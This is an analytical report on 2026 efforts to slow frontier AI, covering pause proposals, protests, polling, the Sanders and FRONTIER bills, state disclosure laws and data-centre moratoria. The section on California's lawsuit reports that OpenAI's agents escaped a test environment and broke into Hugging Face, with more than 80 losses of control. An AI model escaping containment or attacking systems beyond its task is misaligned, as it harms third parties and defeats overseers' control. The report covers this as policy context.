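The AI Futures Project's main reply to the objection is that a slowdown is reversible. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again, with more chips than it had when it stopped. Even being overtaken for a while might not decide the race. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader stands still for 36 months while the follower advances, but the leader finishes the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. This happens because once the follower is in front, it has nobody left to copy. That result depends on the follower being weak, and a country might use a temporary lead to do serious damage, for instance through cyberattacks.

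To restart in time, the United States would also need to know how close its rival is. Public releases give poor warning because a single one can close much of the gap. The same Chinese commentary cites an estimate that K3.1 Pro alone would cut the gap between the best open and closed models on one index from 12 points to 3. A Chinese company with a strong unreleased model could be closer still. The United States would therefore need to plan to restart well before the estimated catch-up time, which would shorten the delay by a few more months.

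The AI Futures Project points out that if China stole the weights of a superhuman model soon after an American company trained it, the United States would immediately lose its lead, however fast the company had raced. Moving more slowly and protecting the weights better could leave the United States further ahead once such models exist.

The objection also depends on the assumption that China would keep racing. The Chinese government has no more reason than the American one to want an AI it can't control, so it might adopt similar limits without a treaty, and a formal agreement on joint restraint could follow. But the United States can't count on this, so the AI Futures Project proposes making the American limit conditional. Regulators would start from the level of risk the United States could achieve alone, tighten the limit if China adopted comparable rules, and relax it if China accelerated.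 This would give China an incentive to slow down, which an unconditional American pause would not.

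## Protests, walkouts and public opinion

Even if the United States could safely slow AI development for six months, its politicians would have to want to. Campaigners are trying to persuade them with marches and walkouts, and a few have broken the law in protest. These actions buy time only if they lead a government or the AI companies to adopt a limit, because they don't slow research directly.

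### What the groups want

The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants governments to agree on a temporary worldwide pause in training the most powerful general AI systems, until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the rules. PauseAI would allow training only if developers can guarantee safety. Nobody can do that today, so the pause could be long.

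Stop AI, an activist group formed in Oakland, California, in 2024, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and some have been arrested.

Stop the AI Race asks each company to promise to pause if the others do too, so that none has to fear losing ground to a less careful rival. A chief executive would give up little by making that promise, but it would have no effect until every company had joined.

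A newer organisation, Irreplaceable, called the "Freeze AI" walkout of October 2026. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched the group in August. The protesters wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set guardrails. Congress could end such a pause by passing a law, even if researchers had learned nothing about safety in the meantime, so this condition is much easier to meet than PauseAI's.

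### Turnout in 2026

Protest crowds have grown but are still small. PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). In spring 2026, about 200 people marched in San Francisco with Stop the AI Race. Tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days in September, and some of its supporters demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street on 15 September. Signing up takes much less effort than marching, though, and later turnouts were far smaller than the number of sign-ups.

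On 20 October, activists held walkouts and rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED counted only about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, far fewer than had marched in the city in spring.

Campaigners marched for an international treaty on 14 November. A week later, PauseAI led a march in London from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, puts the crowd at about 1,000 and reports that most of the marchers were young. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, mentions only "hundreds". PauseAI called the march its largest rally so far, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

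Hundreds more took the same route on 5 December, in a march that the environmental group Extinction Rebellion organised with Pull The Plug, a British campaign against technology companies' control of AI. Their demands were broader and did not centre on a pause, so adding the two London crowds would overstate support for a pause.

### What the polls measure

Far more people are uneasy about AI than have protested against it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too quickly and 8% think it is developing too slowly. The AP-NORC polling centre interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76% thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error for a group a third the size of the sample would be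 about five points, so it isn't certain that most Republicans agree.

These answers are about speed, and someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want job protection or safety tests rather than a pause. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the same poll said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. At least three in ten must therefore want both human control and innovation, and the poll doesn't show which they would give up if they had to choose.

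Older polls did ask about a pause, and in 2023 more than half of Americans supported one on some kinds of AI development. The phrase "some kinds" makes it easy to agree, since each respondent can picture stopping whatever they like least, such as fake videos or autonomous weapons. Support stayed fairly steady across the several framings of the pause question that YouGov tried in April 2023.

Answers to other questions about AI depend heavily on the wording. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll, half of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. But when pollsters asked people about a range of dangers, AI ranked only slightly above asteroids.

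So public support for a short and vaguely described pause seems fairly robust, but it may not extend to a long pause with stated drawbacks. Pollsters would learn more by telling respondents how long the pause would last, which systems it would cover and whether China was taking part, and by mentioning a drawback such as slower medical research.

It is also hard to tell how much people care. In one survey from around 2023, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as the country's most important political issue. But equally few named Medicare or Social Security, and voters react strongly when politicians threaten those programmes, so the low figure doesn't prove indifference. AI had become more prominent by the 2026 elections, but voters who want a slowdown have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while Democrats and Republicans were almost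 level at 23% and 21%.

### From a march to a binding limit

A protest can delay AI only if it attracts attention that changes people's opinions or leads them to act on opinions they already hold, for example as voters, customers or employees. A government or the AI companies must then respond with an enforceable limit.

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops completed this whole sequence in the late 1990s. In 2023, a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests spent 70 to 80 hours studying how the campaigners did it and surveyed six expert historians. The comparison is useful because the campaigners faced rich companies and had no disaster to point to, as nobody had shown that GM food was making people ill.

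Small groups of GM protesters got plenty of attention. Activists dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. The researcher found no GM protest of the period with tens of thousands of people. AI protesters have also had coverage out of proportion to their numbers. In May 2023, for example, a few got coverage when they demonstrated at a London university where OpenAI's Sam Altman was speaking, on a tour that reporters were already following.

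In September 2026, however, the protesters came after the news. Foot describes the surge in sign-ups as a response to reports of AI agents hacking companies and to insiders' warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction. "Suddenly the message clicks," said Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, which had spent three years preparing for such a moment but had been unable to cause it.

The evidence that protest changes opinion is weaker. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. But the mad cow crisis and the cloning of Dolly the sheep also made people nervous about food and genetics in those years, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the campaigners. For AI, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, ran an experiment in which media coverage of extinction risk increased people's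 support for a pause. This evidence is more direct, but it concerns news coverage rather than protest, and opinions that shift after one article may shift back.

Customers helped change company behaviour in the GM case. Friends of the Earth pressured supermarkets, and the British chain Iceland dropped GM products in March 1998. Other large European chains had followed by spring 1999. A boycott of AI would be harder to organise, because many people use the models for free or inside other companies' software.

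Employees may have more influence. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military contract for analysing drone footage, and within months Google announced that it would not renew the contract. But a company can give up one contract much more easily than its main line of research. AI protesters have also appealed to employees, with placards telling OpenAI's staff to quit. Some insiders spoke out or resigned in September 2026, but the protests are unlikely to have caused this, because they grew in response to the insiders' warnings.

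European governments turned opposition to GM crops into policy. From 1997, several banned crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999, five countries refused to approve any new ones, starting an unofficial moratorium that lasted until 2002. Green parties sat in some of these governments, and each country could act without waiting for the rest.

AI campaigners lacked such allies in 2023, which the researcher considered the main reason to doubt that they could win a pause soon. They have some now. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. President Trump, however, has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders).

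The GM campaign reached its moratorium about three years after the first GM imports in 1996, though activists had been organising since the 1980s. Three years is quick for politics, but AI's time horizon would grow about a thousandfold in that time at the latest rate METR reports. AI campaigners would probably have to move faster, or have a law already drafted when public concern next peaks.

### How much other campaigns achieved

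The same researcher also reviewed protests against other technologies, spending between two and five hours on each case. For each outcome, the researcher estimated how many percentage points the protests had added to its probability:

| Outcome | Percentage points added by protest |
|---|---|
| More ambitious British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard solar geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
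| Europe's GM moratorium | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards nuclear arms control | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear power phase-out | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's move | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
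| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are one person's judgements after brief reading, but they show a plausible pattern in which protest achieved most when it opposed a university experiment or sought to change one country's policy, and least when several governments had to agree.

SCoPEx is the clearest case of public opposition causing a delay. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, wrote a public letter opposing a test flight, and Harvard's advisory committee put the test on hold about a month later. But public opposition sways a university more easily than a company that has spent billions of dollars on a technology.

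The British climate case is less encouraging than its place in the table suggests. According to the review, Extinction Rebellion got the government to promise net-zero emissions by 2050 one to three years sooner than it otherwise would have. That promise required little of anyone in 2019, whereas an AI pause would cost companies money from the first day.

Irreplaceable models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* says that a million people filled New York's Central Park in June 1982 and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The movement also collected several million signatures and won referendums in nine states. Reagan, who had earlier suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, later told them "I'm with you". But the first big treaty came five years after the rally, and the two governments never adopted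 the freeze itself. Irreplaceable would need about a thousand times as many people as marched in London in November to match the Central Park crowd.

Lists of past successes can mislead campaigners about how often protest works. The review looked for technologies that governments or researchers had held back and then asked whether protest had helped. If activists had opposed 100 technologies and stopped seven, a study of those seven might correctly find that protest mattered every time. A reader could then conclude that protest usually works, even though it had failed 93 times. Movements that achieve nothing also leave fewer records and attract fewer historians.

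Hindsight also distorts the estimates. In an early version, the researcher treated each outcome as certain once the protests had happened, and so credited the protests with all the remaining probability. The researcher revised the definition after a commenter pointed out that an event that happened may still have been unlikely. Hindsight can also bias the estimates the other way. When protesters stop something early, people may later assume that it would never have worked, and so nobody counts stopping it as a success for protest.

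The cases therefore support Grace's point that restraint is possible, but they don't provide a success rate that an AI campaigner could expect.

### Blocking doors

Stop AI's blockades are civil disobedience, in which protesters openly break a law and accept the legal consequences. A blocked door might delay some employees for a morning, so the blockades can be worthwhile only for the publicity and the trials that follow. In November 2025, the San Francisco public defender's office, which was representing members of the group, had a subpoena served on Altman while he was on stage at a public event.

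Some studies find that disruption raises support for a cause, and others find that it lowers support. When surveyed, experts on social movements rated strategic, non-violent disruption as the most important factor within a protest group's control, especially for causes that the public already favours. This rating isn't evidence that badly planned disruption helps. Research on climate and animal rights campaigns also suggests that a disruptive group can increase support for moderate groups with similar aims, perhaps because the moderates look more reasonable by comparison.

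Some AI campaigners rely on the same effect when they call for a pause. They point to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and undergo outside audits. Several leading AI companies opposed this fairly mild bill, and the governor vetoed it. These campaigners argue that a bill like that might look like a compromise if a pause were a serious possibility. Their reasoning is plausible, but nobody has tested it on AI.

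AI protesters also have more to lose from disruptive tactics than most protesters do. Anti-GM activists had no allies inside Monsanto, but many safety researchers at AI companies share the protesters' fears and could argue for a slowdown from within. A blockade that makes those researchers feel like the enemy could do more harm than its publicity does good. Stop AI also cannot claim to be enforcing the public's wishes, because most people thinking AI is moving too fast does not mean that most people support a permanent ban.

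According to one of Stop AI's leaders, a co-founder of the group punched him in late 2025 over a disagreement about the organisation. The group expelled the co-founder, who disappeared a few days later. Stop AI feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack happened, and the man was still missing in July 2026.

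Giving the warning was clearly the right decision, though it brought Stop AI some very bad publicity. Any group that tells its supporters a company may kill everyone on Earth should expect a few of them to consider violence, and it should decide in advance whom to call.

### A broad coalition and a narrow demand

The 2023 research on GM protests advised AI campaigners to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice. Slogans such as "10% chance of extinction is too high" describe a risk without giving people anyone to be angry with. The research recommended naming the companies responsible and seeking allies with their own grievances, such as artists whose work the companies had used for training.

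The Freeze AI coalition comes close to following that advice. Irreplaceable quotes AI executives and researchers on the dangers of their products, and says the people should decide the future of AI instead of "big tech CEOs". The coalition's partners include National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement (a climate group), Women's March, student and youth organisations, and Stop the AI Race. The organisers refuse to give up careers, backyards, privacy or lives for AI profits, so nurses worried about their jobs and families living beside data centres can march with people who fear extinction.

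Broad movements tend to succeed more often, and unions can supply members and organisers that AI safety groups lack. But a law protecting nurses' jobs or limiting data centres' water use could satisfy many of the safety groups' partners while companies went on training stronger models. The aims can differ widely. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, for example, complains of misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and calls for democratic oversight and regulation, but doesn't mention extinction or a pause.

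Some possible allies reject the extinction argument. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI systems, has called concern about existential risk "corporate-funded junk science". One critic of AI protest does want governments to prevent systems that could kill everyone, but to leave most specialised AI alone. He worries that politicians will hear only that the public dislikes AI, and will restrict useful products without touching the dangerous research.

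The coalition may also look partisan. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans give similar weight to human control of AI and to protecting workers, but differ much more over environmental harm. Many of Irreplaceable's partners are progressive or environmental groups. They bring experienced activists, but could make a demand with support in both parties look like a Democratic one. A campaign that wanted Republican votes for a pause would do better to lead with human control and jobs.

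The partners could keep their separate causes and agree on one minimum demand: which systems developers must stop improving, for how long, and what would end the pause. They would have to settle it before Congress offered something less demanding.

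## Laws and lawsuits that slow developers

A law can slow AI development in four main ways. It can forbid a kind of system, make companies get permission before they train or release one, make them publish their safety plans and report accidents, or make them pay for the harm they cause. Bans and permission requirements can stop work directly. Disclosure and liability rules let a company decide whether to go ahead, so they slow it only if they change its incentives.

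By early December 2026, three American states had passed disclosure laws for frontier AI. Congress had stronger bills before it but had passed none.

### A ban on superintelligence

The Sanders and Casar bill of September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also halt development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get the department's approval before releasing a model (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

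The ban's scope depends on the definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call that AGI rather than superintelligence. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify, and a company could respond by listing the jobs they still do badly. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or helping to design biological weapons. Some existing models can probably deceive people, so this clause might cover products already on sale. Companies would have good reason to contest the definitions in court, and a judge might suspend the ban in the meantime.

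The pause would last until the government had set up the department and written its rules, which could easily take two years. Chinese companies would probably catch up well before then. The bill requires the department to seek an international ban, but the domestic pause would begin without one. A president who disliked the pause could also cut it short by appointing officials who issued weak rules quickly.

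Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". In the same month, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence. Few such bills become law.

### Permission before training or release

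A licensing law delays a model for as long as the regulator takes to review it. But if a company needs approval only for release, it can use the model internally during the review, including for automated AI research, and start training the next one. To slow frontier development, the law has to require approval before training or before internal use. Approval before training is harder to do well because the regulator has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, based on the developer's plans and tests of earlier models.

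OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power the regulator should have. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June 2026, would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing office, to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The evaluation therefore could not delay a release for long. On 10 June, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

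Both proposals need tests that nobody has developed. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. Khan also notes that OpenAI's blueprint never defines the "severe risk" that several of its duties depend on. Defining such terms can take years. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still hasn't decided exactly which incidents companies must report. Congress could forbid releases until the tests exist, but that would amount to a moratorium.

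The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would give the commerce secretary a narrower power to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* puts the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

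The secretary could use this power only with evidence that a particular model was about to cause a disaster. Such evidence is much harder to find than evidence that the whole industry is moving too fast. A company could defeat an order by showing that the danger was not imminent. The bill would also make this power the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on such grounds, which could end the executive branch's current informal licensing.

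### What California and New York gave up

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

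New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and their amendments removed the ban.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training used over 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million | Training used over 10²⁶ operations | Training used over 10²⁶ operations |
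| Duties before training | Safety plan, security and a way to shut the model down | None specific to a training run | None specific to a training run |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

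The state's attorney general enforces each law through the courts. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have asked a judge to stop a violation that threatened public safety, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The bill would still have been much weaker than a licensing requirement, because developers would have judged the risk themselves and needed nobody's approval. It would have delayed a release only if the developer feared that a court would disagree with its judgement.

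SB 53 hardly delays releases. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model, but can do so as late as the day it releases the model. The developer also writes its own safety framework, and the easiest way to comply is to promise little. SB 53's penalties are also much smaller than those in SB 1047. If a model's training compute cost $1 billion, a first violation could have cost the developer $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

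Disclosure may still cause delay indirectly. Legislators can use incident reports as evidence for a stricter law, and prosecutors can enforce a company's published promises. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a disclosure law, and the Illinois version adds independent audits. These audits may not add much. Khan objects to a similar requirement in OpenAI's blueprint because the auditor would check only whether a company had followed its own framework, while the company chose what to leave out of its public reports.

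### Federal override of state law

Many AI companies want Congress to override state AI laws so that they face one set of rules instead of fifty. Congress has refused so far. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to make some federal funding depend on state compliance.

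In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposed a smaller override. For three years, states could not regulate how AI models are developed, but could still regulate how people use them. In exchange, federal law would adopt most of the states' disclosure rules and require audits every six months by private auditors licensed by CAISI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* gives a maximum fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The yearly maximum could ruin a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which the strictest duties begin, but would be less than 1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion.

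Groups from industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act developed from it and also contains an override, which would stop states from giving developers new duties concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

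State laws currently delay developers very little, so overriding them would sacrifice little delay at first. The override would mainly prevent states from passing stronger laws. A three-year override starting in 2027 would last until 2030, covering the years when members of the AI Futures Project expect full coding automation. Khan also warns that Congress could override the state laws before CAISI has working tests, leaving developers with no effective rules. Congress could avoid that gap by postponing the override until the federal system is running.

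### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out after escaping from a test environment. He relies on older, general laws, arguing that OpenAI competed unfairly by misleading the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance because it endangers the public. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

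Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A court order could delay OpenAI considerably. For example, an order to stop testing its strongest models until it could contain them would be a moratorium for one company, imposed without new legislation.

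Civil penalties are less likely to slow OpenAI. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, OpenAI would pay at most $200,000. The penalty could be far larger if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, but the case might take years, and OpenAI could settle it by promising better monitoring.

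OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. If its rivals do have the same problem, an order against OpenAI alone would let them catch up while taking similar risks. A ruling that poorly contained testing is a public nuisance would affect more companies, because they could face the same claim. Such cases could also survive a federal override. The draft Great American AI Act would have suspended SB 53 but left in place the kind of general laws these cases rely on.

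### Making developers pay for harm

Liability slows a company that expects to lose more in court than it would gain by hurrying. Suppose releasing a model a month early earns $500 million and adds a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected damages are $100 million, so the company releases it early. At a 6% chance, the expected damages are $600 million, and the company would do better to wait if courts would reliably make it pay.

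Liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters. A company can't pay more than it owns, so once damages exceed its assets, a worse disaster doesn't increase its potential loss. If people lost control of AI permanently, there might be no court left to award damages. Liability is therefore better suited to serious accidents than to the catastrophe that worries most supporters of a pause.

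Some safety advocates have proposed a charity that would pay for test cases brought by people harmed by AI, much as the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports cases on internet freedom. They hope successful cases would frighten investors and discourage new companies from entering the market. A draft bill from the office of Republican Senator Blackburn would help some of these plaintiffs by placing a legal duty of care on chatbot developers.

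A company that loses a case about its chatbot can fix or restrict the chatbot and continue training stronger models, so a charity that wants to slow frontier development should look for harm that arose from research or testing, as it did at Hugging Face. Weak complaints about a rude chatbot could also distract from stronger ones. Frequent lawsuits might make companies more secretive about their research, and large companies can afford lawyers more easily than small ones.

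### Overregulating on purpose

A few people who fear AI have suggested slowing it with rules that they consider badly designed. Someone who thinks rapid progress will probably kill everyone may prefer even a foolish rule to none. In one plan, campaigners would lobby for a committee on AI bias and public welfare that would have to approve every advanced model. They would also seek burdensome ethics reviews for academic papers, and publicise job losses and discrimination to build support. The plan's author took encouragement from American housing, where a few thousand objectors at council meetings have held back construction.

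The plan is dishonest, because the campaigners would hide their real reason for wanting the rules. Hiding it could make the rules easier to overturn. Federal agencies have to give a reasoned basis for what they do, and in 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because it found the government's stated reason contrived. If the deception came out, people would also have less reason to believe the campaigners when they warned about extinction.

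Many of the burdens would fall on the wrong organisations. Paperwork that costs $20 million a year takes 4% of revenue from a company with revenue of $500 million, but 0.04% from one with $50 billion. Ethics reviews of academic papers would slow universities but not companies' unpublished research. Driving out smaller competitors might leave fewer companies near the frontier, but it wouldn't slow the leaders. Zoning is also a flawed comparison. It holds back housing construction because a builder can't start without permission, whereas an AI company can often keep training models while it fills in forms.

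Bad rules could also turn people against good ones. If a pointless review held up a useful medical tool, opponents would cite it against serious safety laws. One critic of the plan argued that the public would demand regulation anyway as AI grew more powerful, so safety advocates should concentrate on making the rules good. The events of 2026 support that view. Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, and some company leaders are asking for a slower pace, so advocates can argue for delay openly.

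### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), and the publication Transformer judged in November that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But Transformer also found that pro-safety campaign groups did well while the industry's groups did poorly. Politicians may conclude that they can safely support regulation, though the results don't show that voters want a pause.

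Bills that the old Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January, so the sponsors of the ban and the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce them. The bills would then face the president's veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto to favour light regulation over the stricter rules many new members want.

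Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses, so a bill that Trump opposed would need many Republican votes. A ban on superintelligence is very unlikely to get them before he leaves office in January 2029, unless a disaster changes the politics. Some Republicans support narrower measures, such as Obernolte's bill and S. 2938, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 to create a federal testing programme. According to CongressDocket, S. 2938 covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the incidents it addresses include scheming by an AI system.

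Trump wants to override state AI laws, and a Democratic Congress could refuse. Democrats could offer him a limited override in return for independent audits and government power to suspend dangerous models. Such a law would cause little delay by itself, but it would fund the staff and tests the government would need to impose a longer one. Even without a new law, Congress could hold hearings and subpoena the companies.

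States can pass their own AI laws without the president's signature. California's legislature has already passed a bill that could have stopped the release of an AI model, and the governor who vetoed it leaves office in January 2027. A new version could cover any AI company doing business in California, unless Congress overrides state law first.

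## Limiting data centres and chips

Legislators who can't agree on how to judge an AI model could instead limit the compute that companies need to build one. A frontier developer needs chips from a handful of manufacturers, large buildings to house them, and a great deal of electricity. The biggest sites draw a gigawatt or more, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Nobody can build such a site in secret, and the developer usually needs a local permit and a grid connection before opening it.

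### Half the chips, 71% of the pace

Cutting research compute slows research by a smaller proportion, because researchers drop their least promising experiments first and run others on a smaller scale. In Gan's model, the pace of research is assumed to be proportional to the square root of research compute. On that assumption, a company that lost half its research compute would keep about 71% of its pace. To halve the pace, a government would have to take away three quarters of the compute.

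The square root is only an assumption. One forecaster, drawing on interviews and surveys, estimated in spring 2026 that ten times the compute for experiments gives about 2.5 times the research effort. By that estimate, a company with half the compute would keep about 76% of its pace.

A ban on building data centres doesn't take away any chips. It stops companies from adding more, so its effect starts at zero and grows. Under the square-root assumption, once compute stopped growing, the same progress would take this long:

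| Time needed if compute kept growing | Time needed after a freeze, if compute had been doubling every year | Time needed after a freeze, if compute had been doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 12 months | 14 months | 17 months |
| 24 months | 35 months | 52 months |

A freeze that lasted only a year would therefore delay AI progress by a few months at most. These calculations leave out AI's own growing contribution to research, and better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit by getting more out of each chip.

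The same forecaster also tested a freeze in a more detailed model, whose default forecast was that AI would fully automate coding in 2030. Stopping the growth of compute at the start of 2027 delayed that to 2039. A freeze at the start of 2029 delayed it by only about a year, because companies would by then have most of the chips they needed. But even the later freeze lengthened the takeoff period, which is when most supporters of a slowdown want the extra time, from 1.3 years to about four.

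### The moratorium bill in Congress

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop data centre construction, six months before Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) describes the bill as a pause until national safeguards protect workers, consumers and the environment. The sponsors also present it as a way to slow AI itself, and the Office of Bernie Sanders calls it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

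The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Companies couldn't start building such sites, finish those already under way, or upgrade existing ones. The ban on upgrades would stop companies from adding compute by swapping old chips for new ones. The energy secretary could inspect sites and issue subpoenas.

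The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that did all of the following, and that expressly ended the ban:

- required federal approval of AI products before release
- prevented job losses from AI and shared the companies' wealth with the public
- kept new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies
- let affected communities reject a data centre, and made sure that those built created union jobs

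A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions. The conditions also wouldn't limit training or the internal use of models, so once the moratorium ended, companies could build the next generation as fast as their new chips allowed.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the moratorium bill on 24 June with nine cosponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A week later, Siegel and Portuondo found little support for the idea in Congress (*Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). By the end of July, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was threatening a national moratorium if his party won the House (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026).

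Democrats did win, and on 17 November several leading and incoming House members called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). One was Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor. WHYN's *Congressmen Call For Moratorium On Data Centers* (2026) confirms that he was backing this particular bill. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce until January, remains firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, *Daily on Energy*, 2026).

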